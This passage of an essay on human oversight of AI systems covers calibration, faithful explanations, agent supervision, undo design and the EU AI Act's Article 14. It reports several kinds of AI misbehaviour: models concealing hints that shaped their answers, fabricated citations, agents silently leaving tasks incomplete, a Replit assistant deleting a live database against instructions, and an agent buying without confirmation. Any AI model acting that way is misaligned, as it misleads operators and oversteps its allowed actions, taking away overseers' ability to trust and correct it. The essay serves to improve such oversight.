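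In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro, nine tests with 428 questions. The odds of a correct answer rose more than fiftyfold, but not evenly. The most useful comparison gave models the same kind of algebra problem about balanced scales, either in words or in pictures. They nearly mastered the problems in words but improved much more slowly on those in pictures. OpenAI's models showed a similarly uneven pattern on the visual tests. The researchers suspect that the gap comes from a limit in how the models are built, but acknowledge that too little visual training data could also explain it.

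The algebra result is a problem for operators because someone who sees a model solve a problem in text will probably expect it to solve the same problem in a diagram.

As a model becomes more capable, human intuition can also become a poorer guide to which problems are hard for it. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used the internal activity of the open model GPT-OSS-20B to estimate how hard it would find about 4,000 competition mathematics problems. The correlation between these estimates and the problems' known difficulty for school students fell from about 0.65 to 0.45 as the researchers raised the model's reasoning effort. Some of this fall may be a statistical effect, because the estimates may vary little when the model solves nearly every problem. But it suggests that an operator who checks only the problems that look hard to people will miss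 a larger share of the remaining errors as reasoning effort increases.

None of these studies covers the models released in autumn 2026. By mid-2026, some gaps between broad abilities had narrowed, but agents had become only slightly more consistent from run to run.

### Explanations that are readable but not faithful

An explanation is readable if the operator can follow it, and faithful if it describes what produced the output. The mode display in a cockpit takes its reading from the system that flies the aircraft, so a designer can check that the two agree. A language model explains an answer by producing more text, which may be clear and sensible but still leave out what determined the answer.

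In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. They added hints about the answer to test questions and examined cases where a model had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. Both models are old now, so these percentages may not apply to current ones.

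The reasoning level of the SAT model of transparency assumes that an agent can report its own reasons, so unfaithful explanations undermine it. Designers can rely more on evidence other than the agent's account of itself. A coding agent's display could show which files changed, which commands ran and which tests failed, as recorded by ordinary software. Similar displays beside the affected equipment helped the nuclear crews.

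#### Stated confidence

A model can also report how likely it is to be right. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate, had improved noticeably in recent models. The difference in confidence between an agent's successes and its failures had become more reliable on the customer-service tasks but not on the more open-ended ones. Without a reliable difference, operators cannot use even a well-calibrated agent's confidence to decide which results to check.

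*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict, before starting, whether they would succeed at each of 1,140 programming tasks. Most models' predictions were better than chance. In the Claude family, overconfidence tended to fall as models became more capable, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. The experiment excluded step-by-step reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its prediction.

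A developer could read the model's internal activity instead of asking it questions. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this activity to predict, before the model began writing, whether it would succeed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier's score for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high effort, while the model's accuracy rose from 87 to 92 percent. A more complex classifier recovered most of the loss. The developer would need to retest such a classifier after any change to the model or its settings.

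#### Stated limitations

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of explaining a system's limitations in advance. They gave 418 people in the UK an AI tool that classifies photographs of skin lesions. For each of 15 cases, participants saw the tool's melanoma score, a score for how familiar the image was to the tool, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Before starting, some saw no examples, some saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, and one group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the result.

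Only this last disclosure reliably affected calibration, and only when participants judged individual cases rather than the whole system. The set of cases they saw mattered much more than what they had learned beforehand. Participants also found it hard to separate their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy.

Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. This is only weak evidence that experience doesn't help, because participants never found out which predictions were right. But this lack of feedback is common. A person may use an AI tool for medical or legal questions for months without learning which answers were wrong, so a developer can't expect experience to correct a bad first impression.

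### Guessing and unreported obstacles

Operators can rely on a system more safely if it declines to answer when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess on questions they cannot answer correctly.

Such a guessing rate is not an error rate, because it leaves out the questions that a model gets right. Suppose that two imaginary models face 1,000 questions each:

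| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 500 |
| Share of the rest on which it guesses | 59% | 4% |
| Wrong answers | 177 | 20 |
| Questions it declines | 123 | 480 |
| **Share of its answers that are wrong** | **20%** | **4%** |

Model A answers more questions correctly, but one in five of its answers is wrong and nothing marks the wrong ones. Model B is less useful for finding facts quickly but much safer for someone who can't check them. The models are also inconsistent with each other, so a person who has learned that model B's answers are usually correct will trust model A too much after switching.

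Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented. They point out that a model's fabrications come in the same fluent, confident language as its facts, so users lose the cues they would get from a hesitant human adviser.

A similar problem arises when an agent leaves part of a task undone without reporting it. Suppose an operator asks an agent to summarise five reports. If the agent cannot find one and summarises the other four without mentioning the missing report, the operator may assume the summary is complete.

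The crew in Norman's fuel leak example had the same difficulty, because the autopilot kept correcting the imbalance and reported nothing. The remedy is similar. Software outside the model can record a missing file or failed command and put this at the top of the agent's report, so the operator doesn't depend on the model to mention it.

#### Measuring reliance on long answers

Counting how often people accept or reject advice works well for a choice between two vehicles. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that it works less well for language models, whose answers can be partly right or have no agreed standard of correctness. Researchers can adapt the method by planting known errors in an otherwise accurate document, then measuring the share of errors that readers correct and the share of correct statements that they wrongly change. The adapted method still doesn't cover personal advice and other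 questions without a right answer, where Benk and Sokol's doubts about calibration apply most strongly.

Asking users whether their trust is well calibrated is no substitute for comparing their trust with the system's performance. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that those who trusted a system more also rated their trust as better calibrated. But the survey did not measure how well any system performed, and Rehman acknowledges that users who trust a system too much might give the same answers.

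People may also not trust an AI system more after seeing it do useful work. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, showed 157 people a simulated session with a university course adviser. When the adviser made a mistake, participants trusted the adviser less, even though the final schedule was always correct. When an AI assistant visibly caught the mistake, they did not trust the assistant more. Each participant saw only one session, so longer experience might change this.

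### Supervising agents and undoing their work

An agent can carry out many actions before anyone checks them. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. The software that carries out an agent's actions therefore has to enforce the limits on them, because instructions and confirmation requests are not enough if the agent decides whether to respect them.

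Many agents ask for approval before each step, which keeps operators informed only as long as they read the requests. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

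This could be good supervision. Experienced users may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, as the railway signallers did with automatic route setting. Or they may have grown complacent while taking on harder tasks that go wrong more often. As with the signallers, counting interventions doesn't show which were necessary or how many necessary ones were missed. A better study would plant harmful steps in an agent's work and measure how many its users stop, and how soon.

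Designers can make approvals more useful by reserving them for actions that are hard to reverse. An agent could read files and edit a copy of a project freely, but need approval to delete original data, send a message or spend money. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which added friction, or handing over only selected steps of a task, changed how much people relied on AI systems. The effect on safety would depend on whether people used the pause to check the proposed action.

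Undo works better for some agents than for aircraft, because a programmer can restore yesterday's version of a project exactly. But undo needs a copy that the agent cannot alter, and it cannot recall an email or cancel every payment. In a long task, an early mistake may also affect everything that follows, so the record should show which later actions depended on each step. The operator can then go back to the right point and keep the unaffected work.

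Stopping an agent is not always safe. An agent stopped halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in both and others in neither. Its designer has to define points where it can stop safely, and test what happens when an operator stops it between those points.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on what checks can catch its mistakes before they take effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to a person who reviews its work but unacceptable when it runs unsupervised. This argument assumes that the reviewer catches the failures, but the experiments on wrong advice give little reason to take that for granted.

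### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. It does not put general chatbots and coding agents in that category unless someone uses them for such a purpose. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

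- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a way that brings it to a safe state.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

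Under the Act, most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

The list covers most of the operator's work, from forming a mental model to recovery, and resembles the aviation rule on equipment for flight crews. But Article 14 does not specify how a provider should show that overseers catch errors in practice. A provider could supply a warning about automation bias and a stop button without testing either. Awareness is a particularly weak safeguard, since even people who had seen a diagnostic aid fail in training did not check it fully afterwards. Simulator-style trials with planted errors, like those EASA recommends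 for cockpits, would be much better evidence that oversight works.

### Can an operator hold a usable model of such a system?

Human factors researchers have good reason to think that their principles apply to AI systems, because operators still generalise from common cases, weigh trust against self-confidence and overlook what a display doesn't draw attention to. Mica Endsley, who defined situation awareness, argued in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that Bainbridge's warnings are still relevant to AI. Ibrahim and colleagues use Parasuraman and Riley's categories of misuse and disuse, and warn that people who let a model write and reason for them may lose the skills they need to judge its work, as Bainbridge feared would happen to process operators.

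The main doubt is whether operators can form a mental model of an AI system that stays accurate. A Boeing 777 pilot can learn that the autothrottle does not activate automatically in HOLD mode, and this will still be true next year. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the failures of generative AI as local and opaque, because small changes in phrasing, length or formatting can turn good performance into bad in ways that are hard to predict. No course can teach operators to recognize an exception that does not coincide with anything they can see. Developers also release new models every few months, which may remove old exceptions and add others. Endsley herself lists the difficulty of understanding AI and adapting to it among the ironies of AI.

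The doubt is convincing for detailed mental models. An operator cannot know a language model the way a good pilot knows an autopilot, and everyone would fail a test that required this. A coarser mental model may be enough for many purposes. An operator could know roughly how often the system succeeds at each kind of task, which results are easy to check, and which actions cannot be undone. For example, an operator can supervise a coding agent sensibly without predicting any single answer if they know that its code is usually right, that the tests will catch most mistakes, and that a deleted database may be impossible to recover.

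Even this coarse knowledge helps only if success rates within each kind of task are fairly stable and people can keep up with updates. Vafa and colleagues showed participants only one answer, and Biswas and colleagues used an assistant with fixed success rates, so neither study tested this. In an experiment, people could work with a real model for several weeks and predict its success on new tasks, both before and after its successor replaces it. If their predictions were no better than newcomers' before the change, the doubters would be right about mental models in general. If their predictions were better than newcomers' before the change but worsened after it, the problem would be the updates, which developers could address.
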